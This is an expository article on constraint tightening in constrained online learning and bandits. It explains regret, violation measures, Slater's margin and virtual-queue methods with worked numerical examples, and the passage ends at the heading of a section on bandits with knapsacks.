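# Constraint tightening with a strictly feasible margin: bounded and zero violation in constrained online learning

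## What the learner must do, how violation is counted, and what tightening changes

Constraint tightening is a technique from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another and improves as results come in. It is used when the algorithm must keep a total within a limit while still learning how much each decision adds to that total. Such an algorithm usually overshoots the limit because it makes some choices that add a lot before it has evidence that they do. Under tightening, it aims for a slightly stricter limit, so the overshoot falls in the gap between the stricter limit and the real one. This works only if some way of acting satisfies the real limit with room to spare. Tightening also reduces reward, and the reduction can be larger when there is less room.

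### The repeated decision problem

The algorithm, or *learner*, acts over T rounds, and T is the *horizon*. In each round it picks an *action* from a known set and receives a reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that chooses a headline for each visitor and earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site sees whether the visitor clicked that headline, but not whether they would have clicked another. A problem in which the learner sees only the outcome of its own action is called a *bandit* problem. The learner can find out an action's value only by trying it, so it has to try actions it is unsure about, and some of those trials turn out badly.

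Each round can have costs as well as a reward. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests its method on hospital data. The learner assigns each arriving patient to a ward, earns a reward if the patient does not return within 30 days of discharge, and must respect limits on ward capacity, nursing resources and fairness between wards. The *net cost* is the cost minus the allowance, and a net cost of zero or less satisfies the constraint. If a ward has room for 0.2 patients per round on average, its net cost is 0.8 in a round when it receives a patient and -0.2 in a round when it receives nobody.

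A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Randomness matters more here than in problems without constraints. Suppose an advertiser can buy a large advertisement, with reward 0.9 and net cost +0.6, or use a free listing, with reward 0.3 and net cost -0.4. Only the free listing respects the limit by itself. A policy that buys the advertisement in 40% of rounds also respects the limit, since its average net cost is 0.4 × 0.6 - 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. It earns 0.54 per round on average.

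*Regret* is the reward of the best policy that satisfies the real constraints, minus the reward the learner collected. If the advertiser's learner averages 0.5 per round over 10,000 rounds, its regret is 400. A learner can achieve negative regret by violating the constraints. If it bought the advertisement every time, its regret would be -3,600, but it would overspend by 6,000. Results in this field therefore include bounds on both regret and violation.

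The definition allows more than one benchmark. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, distinguish a benchmark that satisfies the constraint on average from one that satisfies it in every round. If the allowance is 0 or 2 units with equal chance, an action that uses 1 unit satisfies the constraint on average but violates it half the time. Low regret against the every-round benchmark is a weaker guarantee, because that benchmark has fewer actions to choose from.

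The same terms apply in reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the state the learner acts in next. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with states, rewards and a limit on expected total cost. The learner typically plays many episodes of several steps each, and an episode takes the place of a round.

### Two ways to count violation

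The net cost of round t is g_t. *Cumulative violation* is the sum of g_1 through g_T if that sum is above zero, and zero otherwise, so rounds with negative net cost offset rounds with positive net cost. *Positive violation* is the sum of only the net costs above zero, so it allows no offsetting.

The two measures can differ by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, Aggarwal (2026) gives the example of a sequence that alternates between -1 and +1 for an even number of rounds. The values sum to 0, so cumulative violation is 0. Half the rounds exceed the limit by 1, so positive violation is T/2, or 5,000 when T is 10,000. Aggarwal also defines a measure between the two, the largest net violation over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which is 1 for this sequence. This measure suits a battery or a credit line, where savings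 refill a reserve only up to its capacity, so a surplus from long ago cannot offset a later excess.

A bound on positive violation implies the same bound on cumulative violation, but the reverse fails because of what *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls "error cancellations". The right measure depends on what the cost represents. Cumulative violation suits costs that balance out over time, such as energy use and average latency. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, give the example of a cloud service that may exceed its latency threshold on some jobs as long as the share stays under, say, 5%. Positive violation suits constraints such as keeping a car in its lane, where staying in the lane yesterday does not make up for crossing the middle of the road today. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial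 Constraints* (2025) compares the two definitions and justifies the stricter one on the grounds that a learner should not be able to make up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

The difference also shows up in experiments. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) tested standard learners whose policies swung back and forth across the limit. These learners did better than the paper's modified learners on the measure that allows offsetting, but their violation on the strict measure grew in proportion to the number of episodes because the swings never died out. Readers have to check which measure a theorem uses, because the name may not identify it. Aggarwal notes that several papers write "CCV", for cumulative constraint violation, when they mean the sum of positive parts.

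Basic tightening reduces cumulative violation but can leave positive violation almost unchanged. If the learner in the alternating example aimed for an average net cost of -0.03 instead of 0, it would choose the higher-cost action in 48.5% of rounds instead of 50%, and positive violation would fall only from 5,000 to 4,850. Reducing positive violation further requires methods that damp the swings in net cost from round to round.

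### Expected cost and realized cost

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both a limit on expected cost, averaged over all randomness in the problem, and a limit that the realized cost must respect with probability 1. The expected-cost limit also allows offsetting across runs, since runs below the limit make up for runs above it. A learner that ends 100 over the limit in half of all runs and 100 under in the other half has no violation in expectation, but someone who operates one such system has a 50% chance of ending 100 over.

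The distinction also affects what counts as a violation within a round. In the alternating example, suppose the learner tosses a fair coin each round to choose between the action with net cost +1 and the action with net cost -1. The expected net cost of this policy is 0 in every round, so positive violation is 0 if one scores the policy and about T/2 if one scores the actions the coin selected. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* defines positive violation for random costs by scoring policies, as do most papers on CMDPs.

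For cumulative violation, the gap between expected and realized cost is moderate, and tightening can cover it. Suppose realized costs vary independently around their mean from round to round, with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 rounds the total has a standard deviation of 100, so a policy that meets the limit exactly on average will exceed it in about half of all runs. If the policy aims 0.03 lower per round, its expected total is 300 below the limit, or three standard deviations, and only about one run in 700 exceeds the limit. Liu, Li and colleagues prove a result of this type. They define violation in expectation, then show that after an initial period the probability that the realized total exceeds the limit shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of rounds.

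### How a learner overshoots by about √T

Many of the learners in this literature are *primal-dual*. They put a price on net cost and pick the action with the highest value of reward minus price times net cost. After each round the price goes up if the round was over its allowance and down if it was under, but never below zero. The price is the *dual variable*, or Lagrange multiplier, of the constraint. In the version of Zhou and Ji the update is

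new price = old price + g_t / V,

held between zero and a ceiling, with estimates standing in for the unknown rewards and costs. The number V sets how slowly the price moves.

In the advertiser example, suppose the true values are known, the price is 0.5, and V is 100. The advertisement scores 0.9 - 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the free listing scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The learner buys the advertisement at a net cost of 0.6, which raises the price by 0.006 to 0.506. It keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6, where both actions score 0.54. Above that price the listing scores higher, so the learner chooses it and the price drops back. From then on, the learner alternates between the two in roughly the right proportion.

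If the price starts at zero, it cannot reach 0.6 until the learner has overspent by 60, because it moves by g_t/100 each round. This takes 100 rounds of advertisements. After that, the price hovers around 0.6 until the end, and the total overspend hovers around 60 because the price is the total divided by 100. Many papers track the total instead of the price and call it a *virtual queue*. This is a running total of overspending, never below zero, that the learner divides by V to get the price.

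A smaller V would make the price catch up sooner, but the price would also react to each round in larger steps, which adds error. Zhou and Ji's analysis contains one error term proportional to V, from the slow start, and another proportional to T/V, from the large steps. Their sum is smallest when V is of order √T, which makes both terms of order √T. With 10,000 rounds, V = 100 and the advertiser overshoots by 60. With a million rounds, V = 1,000 and the overshoot is 600.

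Estimation error adds violation of the same order. After n trials of an action, the learner's estimate of its average cost is typically off by roughly 1/√n, and summing 1/√n over T rounds gives about 2√T. Learners of this kind usually use a high estimate of each action's reward and a low estimate of its cost, because otherwise they might drop a good action after a few unlucky trials. The low cost estimates lead to overspending. Zhou and Ji prove that their learner, without tightening, keeps both regret and cumulative violation to order √T, up to logarithmic factors when reward and cost are linear functions.

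The pattern was the same in reinforcement learning. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list five earlier algorithms, all with regret and violation of order √K over K episodes. The average violation per episode approaches zero as K grows, but the total grows without bound, which they argue may be unacceptable for autonomous vehicles or power systems.

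### Slater's condition

Tightening requires a policy with an expected net cost of at most -δ on every constraint, for some δ greater than 0. This assumption is *Slater's condition*, from convex optimization, and δ is the *margin*. In the advertiser's case, the free listing gives a margin of 0.4. Zhou and Ji require only that such a policy exist, and it may be a random mix of actions, none of which is safe for every constraint on its own. The learner does not need to know this policy, but many algorithms need the value of δ.

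Even before any tightening, the margin keeps the price down. If the best policy earns reward r* per round and the strictly feasible policy earns r_0, the ideal price is at most (r* - r_0)/δ, a standard result that Zhou and Ji use to set their ceiling. For the advertiser this gives (0.54 - 0.3)/0.4 = 0.6, the price reached in the worked update. With a small margin the ideal price can be high, and the learner overspends for longer before its price reaches that level. Yu and colleagues describe the same effect as a drift, in which the margin shortens a long virtual queue by an amount proportional to δ each round. The resulting bound on violation is of order √T/δ for an algorithm that Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei published in 2017. Yu and colleagues replace this drift with a correction term in the price update and need no margin, but their violation still grows as √T log T.

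*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) tests an untightened primal-dual learner at several margins. Mean violation was 10.19 at a margin of 0.05, 6.73 at 0.15, and zero from 0.3 upwards, where the learner no longer came near the limit. The paper presents this as agreement with the 1/δ in its bound. Violation did fall as the margin grew, but tripling the margin cut it by only a third, whereas strict proportionality to 1/δ would have cut it by two thirds. The bound is therefore better read as an upper limit on violation than as a prediction of its size.

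### The accounting

Let the learner pretend that every round costs ε more than it does. In the price update, g_t becomes g_t + ε, and nothing else in the algorithm has to change. The learner now works towards an average net cost of -ε. It will overshoot this target too. Suppose the overshoot is at most C√T for some constant C:

(g_1 + ε) + … + (g_T + ε) ≤ C√T.

Move the T copies of ε to the other side:

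g_1 + … + g_T ≤ C√T - εT.

With ε = C/√T, the right-hand side is zero, so the real limit holds at the end of the run even though the learner missed its own, tighter target by as much as before. A slightly smaller ε leaves a constant on the right, which is called *bounded violation*. Recent theorems use almost the same subtraction. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), tightening the limit by ε over K episodes lowers the bound on violation by Kε.

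The stricter target costs reward, and a short argument bounds how much. Take the best policy for the real limit, whose expected net cost is at most 0, and the strictly feasible policy, whose expected net cost is at most -δ. In each round, follow the first with probability 1 - ε/δ and the second with probability ε/δ. The expected net cost of this mix is at most

(1 - ε/δ) × 0 + (ε/δ) × (-δ) = -ε,

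so the mix meets the tighter limit. Its reward falls short of the best policy's by (ε/δ)(r* - r_0). With rewards between 0 and 1 that is at most ε/δ per round, the figure Liu, Li and colleagues obtain. The best policy for the tighter limit does at least as well as the mix, so the tighter limit costs at most ε/δ per round. The argument requires ε ≤ δ, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The learner never has to carry out the mix, which serves only to show that a good enough policy exists.

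Regret against the real benchmark is then at most the learner's regret against the best policy for the tighter limit, plus εT/δ. When ε = C/√T, this extra term is C√T/δ. Regret was already of order √T, so for a fixed margin δ, tightening raises the constant without changing the growth rate, but it reduces violation from order √T to zero.

The learner needs a valid bound C before it starts, and proofs tend to give bounds that are larger than necessary. A C twice as large as necessary doubles the reward lost to tightening. The proof by Liu, Li and colleagues requires a tightening of about 2.4/√t in round t with one constraint, and more with several, but they used 1/√t in the hospital experiment.

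The guarantee with a constant ε also covers only the end of the run. If the overshoot at time t can be as large as C√t, the bound on the real violation at that time is C√t - Ct/√T, which peaks at C√T/4 a quarter of the way through the run. A tightening that starts large and shrinks, ε_t = C/(2√t), subtracts nearly C√t from the bound by every time t and does not require the learner to know T. Its total over the run is about the same, so the loss in reward is too. In the earliest rounds, though, ε_t is larger than δ, so no policy meets the tightened constraint.

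### A worked example

Let T be 10,000 and C be 3. The learner overshoots its own target by up to 3 × 100 = 300, so it needs ε = 3/100 = 0.03. It has three actions:

- an ordinary one, with reward 1 and net cost 0;
- a safe one, with reward 0 and net cost -δ;
- a tempting one, with reward 1 and net cost +1.

The best policy for the real limit always plays the ordinary action and earns 10,000. The tempting action earns the same reward, so a learner that has not yet measured the costs cannot tell the two apart. If it plays the tempting action 300 times and the ordinary one the rest of the time, it ends 300 over the limit.

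To reach an average net cost of -0.03, a policy must play the safe action, which earns nothing, in a share 0.03/δ of the rounds. The tempting action doesn't help, because it has a higher cost than the ordinary one and the same reward. The mix in the general argument is therefore the best policy here, and the loss from tightening is exactly ε/δ. The last column of the table gives the smallest horizon at which any policy can meet the tighter limit.

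| Margin δ | Share of rounds on the safe action | Reward lost out of 10,000 | Smallest horizon T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 600 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3,000 | 900 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | no policy meets the limit | – | 90,000 |

In every row where the limit can be met, tightening cancels the same 300 units of overshoot. Cancelling each unit reduces reward by 1/δ, which is 2 at a margin of 0.5, 10 at 0.1 and about 33 at 0.03. The advertiser loses less reward per unit because its strictly feasible action earns 0.3 instead of 0. A tightening of 0.006, enough to cancel its overshoot of 60, reduces its reward by (0.006/0.4) × 0.24 = 0.0036 per round, or 36 in total.

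When δ is below 0.03, even playing the safe action in every round leaves the average above the target. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that the tightened problem may have no solution for this reason. A primal-dual learner can still run, because some action scores highest at any value of the dual variable. But the dual variable keeps rising towards its upper bound, if it has one, and the learner shifts towards the action that adds least to the average.

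The last column follows from the requirement ε ≤ δ. With ε = C/√T this reads C/√T ≤ δ, and so

T ≥ (C/δ)².

A margin ten times smaller needs a horizon a hundred times longer. In practice the horizon must be longer still, because the safe policy's margin from the tighter limit is only δ - ε, and C tends to grow as that margin shrinks. Zhou and Ji therefore keep ε to at most δ/2, which makes the required horizon four times as long, T ≥ (2C/δ)². A learner can meet the original condition and still lose its entire reward, as the one in the example does at T = (C/δ)². To lose no more than a tenth of it, the learner needs T ≥ (10C/δ)², which is 3,600 rounds at a margin of 0.5 and 90,000 at a margin of 0.1.

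## Online convex optimization, 2012 to 2020: tightening, and bounded violation without it

An early use of tightening was to save computation. In *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011, journal version 2012), Mahdavi, Jin and Yang studied a learner that knows its constraints exactly but violates them in some rounds because obeying them every time takes too much computation. Its violation could grow as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Tightening removed the violation but raised the regret bound to the same order. By 2016 Hao Yu and Michael Neely had obtained bounded violation in the same problem without tightening. Their proof assumes that the constraint stays the same from round to round, so it does not apply to a learner whose costs are noisy.

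### Known constraints, unknown losses

In each round of *online convex optimization*, the learner picks a point x_t, a list of numbers such as the output of each plant in a power grid. The learner then sees a convex loss function f_t, which gives the loss of every point it could have picked, so it gets more information than in a bandit problem. But the losses can change arbitrarily over time, and an adversary may choose them. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single point that satisfies the constraints.

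A method Martin Zinkevich published in 2003 keeps regret to order √T when the learner must stay inside a permitted set in every round. The learner takes a short step in the direction that reduces the latest loss fastest. If the step leaves the permitted set, the learner moves to the nearest permitted point. This correction, called a *projection*, takes one formula when the set is a ball, but it requires solving a separate optimization problem when many constraints define the set. If the decision is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, as in some methods that learn distances between data points, every round requires a full eigendecomposition.

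Mahdavi and colleagues project only onto a ball of radius R that contains the permitted set. They ask for each constraint g_i only in the long run:

g_i(x_1) + … + g_i(x_T) ≤ 0.

The constraint functions are fixed and known to the learner from the start, so it violates them only because its Lagrange multipliers start too low and adjust slowly. Satisfying the constraints in total over the T rounds is also enough for a learner that needs one final decision. Because g_i is convex, the average of x_1 through x_T satisfies the constraint whenever the sum of g_i(x_t) is at most zero.

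### Why a fixed penalty fails

The simplest way to discourage violation is to add it to the loss with a fixed weight. Mahdavi and colleagues state that for every such weight there are losses and a constraint for which regret or violation grows in proportion to T.

A one-dimensional case shows the problem. Let the learner pick a number x between -2 and 2, with loss x and the constraint x ≥ 1, so that the net cost is 1 - x. With a weight of 0.5, the penalized loss below 1 is

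x + 0.5 × (1 - x) = 0.5 + 0.5x,

which still falls as x falls. A learner that starts below 1 drifts down to -2 and stays there, 3 over the limit in every round. A weight of 1.5 would push it back towards 1, but if the loss were 2x, that weight would fail in the same way. The weight has to exceed a ratio that depends on how steep the losses are, and the learner has not seen them yet.

Squaring the penalty creates a different problem. With loss x and penalty (p/2)(1 - x)², the minimum is at x = 1 - 1/p for any p large enough to keep that point in range, so the learner settles at a violation of 1/p per round. A larger p reduces this violation but makes the penalized loss steeper, and the paper's regret bound grows as p√T.

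### A price that responds to violation

Mahdavi and colleagues' learner keeps a multiplier λ for each constraint. In each round it takes a gradient descent step of size η on f_t(x) + λg(x). It then adds ηg(x_t) to the multiplier and subtracts a small amount proportional to the multiplier, which stops it from growing too large. Because η is of order 1/√T, the multiplier changes about as slowly as in the primal-dual learner described earlier.

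For one constraint, the analysis leads to an inequality of the form

regret + S²/(c√T) ≤ a√T,

where S is the cumulative violation and a and c do not depend on T. Since S² cannot be negative, regret is at most a√T. A bound on S also requires a lower bound on regret, which can be negative. Mahdavi and colleagues use the crudest one available. If the loss can vary by at most F in a round, regret is at least -FT, and so

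S² ≤ c√T × (a√T + FT).

The right-hand side is of order T^(3/2), so S is of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for T = 10,000, compared with 100 for √T. The extra growth comes from the term FT, which allows for a learner that gains the full F from overspending in every round.

### Tightening to reach zero violation

To remove the violation, Mahdavi and colleagues first merge all the constraints into their maximum, g(x) = max g_i(x), so that the learner needs only one Lagrange multiplier. If the maxima sum to zero or less over all rounds, so do the values of every constraint. But the merged constraint is stricter than necessary. If two constraints have values of +1 and -1 in one round and -1 and +1 in the next, each constraint's values sum to 0, but the maxima sum to 2.

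The learner then runs as before with g(x) + ε in place of g(x). Let x_ε be the best fixed point for the tighter limit. The same analysis bounds the learner's loss relative to x_ε by a√T, with a slightly different constant a, and its overshoot of the tighter limit by bT^(3/4):

g(x_1) + … + g(x_T) + εT ≤ bT^(3/4).

Choosing ε = bT^(-1/4) makes εT equal to the right-hand side, so the real constraint holds at the end of the run. The learner must know b, which depends on the range and steepness of the functions and the size of the ball.

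What remains is the difference between x_ε and the best point for the real limit. Mahdavi and colleagues bound it by Gε/σ per round, where G limits how steep the losses are and σ is a lower bound on the steepness of the constraint at the tighter boundary. Regret against the real benchmark is then at most

a√T + (bG/σ)T^(3/4).

In the earlier analysis, overshoot and regret were both of order √T, so tightening did not change the growth rate of regret. Here the bound on overshoot grows faster than the bound on regret, so tightening enough to cancel the overshoot raises regret to that faster rate.

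The horizon must also be longer. The tighter limit can be met only if ε ≤ δ, which now means T ≥ (b/δ)⁴. With b = 1, a margin of 0.1 requires 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.01 requires 100 million. The bound still allows an excess of order T^(3/4) partway through the run.

For linear constraints, Mahdavi and colleagues use *mirror prox*. The learner takes a trial step, measures slopes at the trial point, then uses those slopes to step from its original point. This makes overshoot and regret of the same order, so tightening no longer changes the rate.

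| Constraints | Tightening ε | Regret | Violation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | √T | T^(3/4) |
| General | order T^(-1/4) | T^(3/4) | zero |
| Linear | none | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Linear | order T^(-1/3) | T^(2/3) | zero |

The paper also covers a learner that can only measure the constraint function at two points near its decision in each round. The untightened rates for general constraints still hold, with the violation bounded in expectation.

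### Steepness at the boundary, and how it relates to the margin

The factor G/σ comes from the optimality condition at x_ε, the best point under the tightened constraint. If x_ε lies on the tightened boundary, the gradient of the total loss there balances the constraint gradient times the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The total loss over T rounds has gradient norm at most GT, and the constraint has gradient norm at least σ by assumption, so the multiplier is at most GT/σ. Tightening by ε therefore adds at most εGT/σ to the total loss. Geometrically, a point has to move a distance of about ε/σ to lower the constraint value by ε, and each unit of distance adds at most G to the loss in each round.

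The mixing argument gives a similar bound from the margin. In a convex problem, the mix lies a fraction ε/δ of the way from the best point to a strictly feasible one. Points in the ball are at most 2R apart, so moving from the best point to the mix adds at most 2RGε/δ to the loss per round.

Convexity connects the two assumptions. Suppose the net cost is -ε at a point on the tighter boundary and -δ at a strictly feasible point at most 2R away. The net cost then falls by δ - ε over that distance. A convex function falls at least as fast at the start of such a path as it does on average, so

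σ ≥ (δ - ε)/(2R).

Slater's condition therefore implies the steepness that Mahdavi and colleagues assume, as long as ε is less than δ. If ε is at most δ/2, their bound on the per-round loss from tightening is at most 4RGε/δ, twice the bound from mixing.

Steepness can also give a better estimate than the margin alone. Suppose x must lie between -0.01 and 0.01, so the net cost is |x| - 0.01. The margin is only 0.01, but the slope at the boundary is 1, so tightening by 0.001 moves the best point by at most 0.001. The mixing argument gives the same answer if it uses the distance to the strictly feasible point, 0.01, instead of the general bound 2R. When the margin is small, tightening can move the best point a long way if the strictly feasible point is far away compared with the margin.

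For linear constraints, the paper replaces the assumption with the condition that no weighted average of the directions in which the constraints increase is shorter than σ. Mahdavi and colleagues present this as mild, since it holds whenever the directions are linearly independent. But it excludes some easy problems, such as one with the constraints x ≤ 1 and -x ≤ 1. These increase in opposite directions, which average to zero, although x = 0 satisfies both with a margin of 1. The paper lists relaxing the assumption as an open problem.

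### A virtual queue that has to shrink

That paper also left open whether a learner could keep regret to order √T with violation below T^(3/4) for general constraints. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, gave a learner that achieves √T regret and bounded violation without tightening its limit. The journal version followed in 2020.

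With a single constraint, it keeps a virtual queue Q that starts at zero. After each round it updates

Q_(t+1) = max(Q_t + s g(x_t), -s g(x_t)), with s = T^(1/4).

The queue never falls below zero, and it rises by at least s g(x_t) in every round. Summing over the run gives

g(x_1) + … + g(x_T) ≤ Q_(T+1)/s.

Violation therefore stays bounded if the queue never exceeds a constant multiple of T^(1/4).

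To choose its next point, the learner minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the latest loss, approximated by a straight line;
- the net cost g(x), multiplied by a price of s(Q_(t+1) + s g(x_t));
- a charge for moving, α times the squared distance from x_t, with α of order √T.

Now suppose some point x̂ has a net cost of at most -δ. The learner could move there in any round. The charge for moving would be at most of order √T, the loss would change by at most a constant, and the second term would be about -sQδ. The point that the learner actually picks must score at least as well as x̂ on the sum of the three terms. If Q is large enough for the second term to dominate, the chosen point must have a negative net cost too. In the proof this becomes a bound on the change in the squared queue:

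change in Q²/2 ≤ -sδQ + K√T,

where K depends on the steepness of the functions, the range of net costs and the size of the set, but not on T. The right-hand side is negative whenever

Q > K√T/(sδ) = KT^(1/4)/δ.

Above this level, the queue must shrink in the next round. Below it, the queue can grow, but by at most s times the largest net cost G in one round. It can therefore never exceed KT^(1/4)/δ + GT^(1/4), and dividing by s = T^(1/4) leaves

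violation ≤ K/δ + G.

If the slopes, the range of net costs and the diameter of the set are all 1, Yu and Neely's constants give a violation of at most 2 + 5/δ for any horizon T. This bound is 12 at a margin δ of 0.5, 52 at 0.1 and 502 at 0.01. Regret is at most 3.5√T, whatever the margin.

The learner needs the horizon and a bound on the steepness of the constraint, which it can compute from the known constraint function, but it does not need δ as an input. The strictly feasible point appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to find it. If the horizon is unknown, the learner can restart in blocks of doubling length (2, 4, 8 rounds and so on). Each block adds at most a constant violation, and about log₂ T blocks fit into T rounds, so the total violation is at most of order log T.

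Without a strictly feasible point, the queue is not guaranteed to fall once it reaches that level. The regret analysis still bounds it at order √T, and dividing by s gives a violation of order T^(1/4). *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists both rates for this algorithm, T^(1/4) in general and a constant under Slater's condition.

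### Why the price can move quickly

The price in this algorithm responds much more strongly to net cost than in the learners described so far. It is roughly s times the queue, so a net cost of g raises it by about g√T, compared with about g/√T in the earlier primal-dual update. Suppose the advertiser, with T = 10,000 and an ideal price of 0.6, knows its costs, chooses a probability of buying the large advertisement, and counts expected net cost. An accumulated overspend of 0.006 then raises the price to 0.6, while the earlier update needed an overspend of 60.

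A fast price normally adds a lot of error. Each update of the squared queue contributes a term of s²g(x_t)², which is up to √T per round when net costs are at most 1. Added up over T rounds, such terms would make the bound on regret useless. Yu and Neely avoid this by including s g(x_t) in the price, which amounts to a guess that the next net cost will resemble the last one. After this change, the main leftover in round t is half of

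s²g(x_(t+1))² - s²g(x_t)².

These differences cancel when summed over the run, except for the first and last terms. A second leftover term depends on the error in the guess, g(x_(t+1)) - g(x_t). Since the constraint function is fixed, this error is small when the learner moves only a little, and the penalty for moving offsets it.

Yu and Neely tested the algorithm over 5,000 rounds with two-dimensional decisions and three linear constraints. They compared it with the untightened learner of Mahdavi and colleagues and with two settings of an algorithm that Rodolphe Jenatton, Jim Huang and Cédric Archambeau published in 2016. The new algorithm had the smallest violation, and its regret was similar to that of the two learners with √T guarantees.

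Bounded violation also limits the loss that tightening adds for a learner that does know its margin. With the constants above and a margin of 0.1, the learner can bring violation to zero by the end of the run by spreading a total tightening of 60 over it. This is slightly more than the violation bound of 52 because tightening reduces the remaining margin. By the mixing argument, the tightening adds at most 60/0.1 = 600 to the total loss, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. The bound on the rest of the learner's regret is 350 in the shorter run and 3,500 in the longer one.

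### Earlier uses of the idea

Yu and Neely took the virtual queue from the control of communication networks. There the queue can be real, such as data waiting for transmission, and a controller has to balance power use against the growing backlog. They cite Neely's 2003 dissertation on satellite and wireless networks for the method, called *drift-plus-penalty*. "Drift" is the change in the squared queue, and "penalty" is the cost to be kept low. In the original setting, the controller observes the current cost function before it acts, whereas the learner in online convex optimization has to act first.

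Other methods directly use the upper bound that Slater's condition puts on the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, Yu, Neely and Wei (2017) mention an earlier primal-dual method of this kind for problems with a fixed objective and fixed constraints. It needs such a bound as an input, which they note is usually unknown in practice. A virtual queue doesn't need this input, because the margin limits how far the queue can grow.

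### When constraints change arbitrarily

All of these results assume a fixed constraint function. If an adversary can change it in every round, no learner can guarantee both low regret and low violation against the natural benchmark. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved this with a game that has only two actions and one constraint. In each round, the learner picks an action, and its opponent, Nature, picks one of two conditions. The constraint is that the average cost must be at most zero.

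| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | reward 1, net cost -1 | reward 1, net cost +1 |
| Action 2 | reward 0, net cost -1 | reward -1, net cost -1 |

Action 2 always has a net cost of -1, so the problem has a margin of 1 in every round. The benchmark is the best fixed mix of the two actions that satisfies the constraint over the whole run, chosen with knowledge of how often each condition occurred. If condition B occurs in at most half the rounds, the benchmark is action 1 in every round, because its savings under condition A offset its excess under condition B. The reward is then 1 per round.

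Nature starts by playing condition B. If the learner keeps playing action 1 more than three quarters of the time, its average net cost stays above 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5, and its violation grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, the learner must eventually reduce its share of action 1 to three quarters or less. Nature then plays condition A for as many rounds as it has just played condition B, and then repeats the cycle.

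Suppose the first phase lasts 5,000 rounds and the learner plays action 1 in 3,750 of them. It earns 3,750 - 1,250 = 2,500. Even if it earns the maximum in the next 5,000 rounds, it finishes with 7,500. Playing action 1 in all 10,000 rounds would have earned 10,000 with a total net cost of exactly zero, but the learner could not safely do this because it could not know during the first phase that condition A would follow. Mannor and colleagues prove that any learner that satisfies the constraint in the long run is repeatedly held to an average reward of at most 7/8 at times when the benchmark is 1.

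Neither tightening nor a larger margin can fix this, because the benchmark can offset violation in earlier rounds with slack from later rounds, which the learner has not yet seen. Mannor and colleagues also worked out what a learner can guarantee when there is a single constraint. In this game, the guarantee is a reward of 1 - q per round, where q is the share of rounds with condition B. When q is one half, the guaranteed reward is 0.5, compared with a benchmark of 1.

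Later work mostly weakened the benchmark. One option is the every-round benchmark described earlier. In the game above, it could play action 1 with probability at most one half and would earn only 2,500 over the 10,000 rounds. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a compromise in which the benchmark must stay within budget over every window of K rounds. A longer window makes the benchmark harder to match, because it can exceed the budget in more rounds and make up for it in others.

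### Why random constraints bring back √T

Yu, Neely and Wei avoided the impossibility result in a different way. They kept the benchmark that satisfies the constraint on average, but assumed that each round's constraint function is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The capacity of a wireless link, for example, varies randomly over time. The learner sees each function only after choosing its point. Slater's condition now applies to expected net cost, so even the strictly feasible point may exceed the limit in individual rounds.

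The cancellation that allowed the multiplier to update quickly no longer works when the constraints are random. With a fixed constraint, a learner that stays at the same point gets the same constraint value in the next round. With random constraints, the value at that point can be +1 in one round and -1 in the next. The last value is then a poor guess for the next, and a penalty for moving cannot offset the difference.

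Yu, Neely and Wei therefore use the slow price described earlier, which is the queue divided by V, with V of order √T. The ideal price can be of order 1/δ, so the queue can reach order √T/δ.

The margin still reduces the queue, but only on average and over many rounds. The penalty for moving is now of order T, which is too large to offset in a single round, so the proof considers √T rounds at a time. Once the queue is above a threshold of order √T/δ, its expected value falls by at least δ/2 per round on average over the next √T rounds. Yu, Neely and Wei then prove a general lemma that turns this average decline into a bound on the expected queue. They obtain expected regret of order √T and expected violation of order √T/δ, with an extra factor of about log(1/δ) in the explicit constants when the margin is small. With high probability, both regret and violation are of order √T log T. The 2026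 algorithm of Kihyun Yu and colleagues needs no margin in this setting.

For a fixed margin δ, the 2017 bound gives an overshoot of C√T, where C is of order 1/δ, ignoring the logarithm. By the earlier accounting, a tightening of order 1/(δ√T) cancels this overshoot in expectation but adds up to order √T/δ² to the regret. To set the tightening, the learner also has to know the margin or a lower bound on it. All of this assumes that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, which a bandit learner does not.

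## Bandits with knapsacks, from 2013: learning on a reduced budget

A bandit learner usually has to estimate or assume its margin, but it knows the margin exactly if it has a fixed stock of a resource and can always choose to use none of it. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model of this case, named after the problem of packing a bag of limited size. Play stops when the stock runs out, so the learner cannot keep overusing the resource, and tightening the budget serves to keep play from ending early.

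### What happens when the budget runs out

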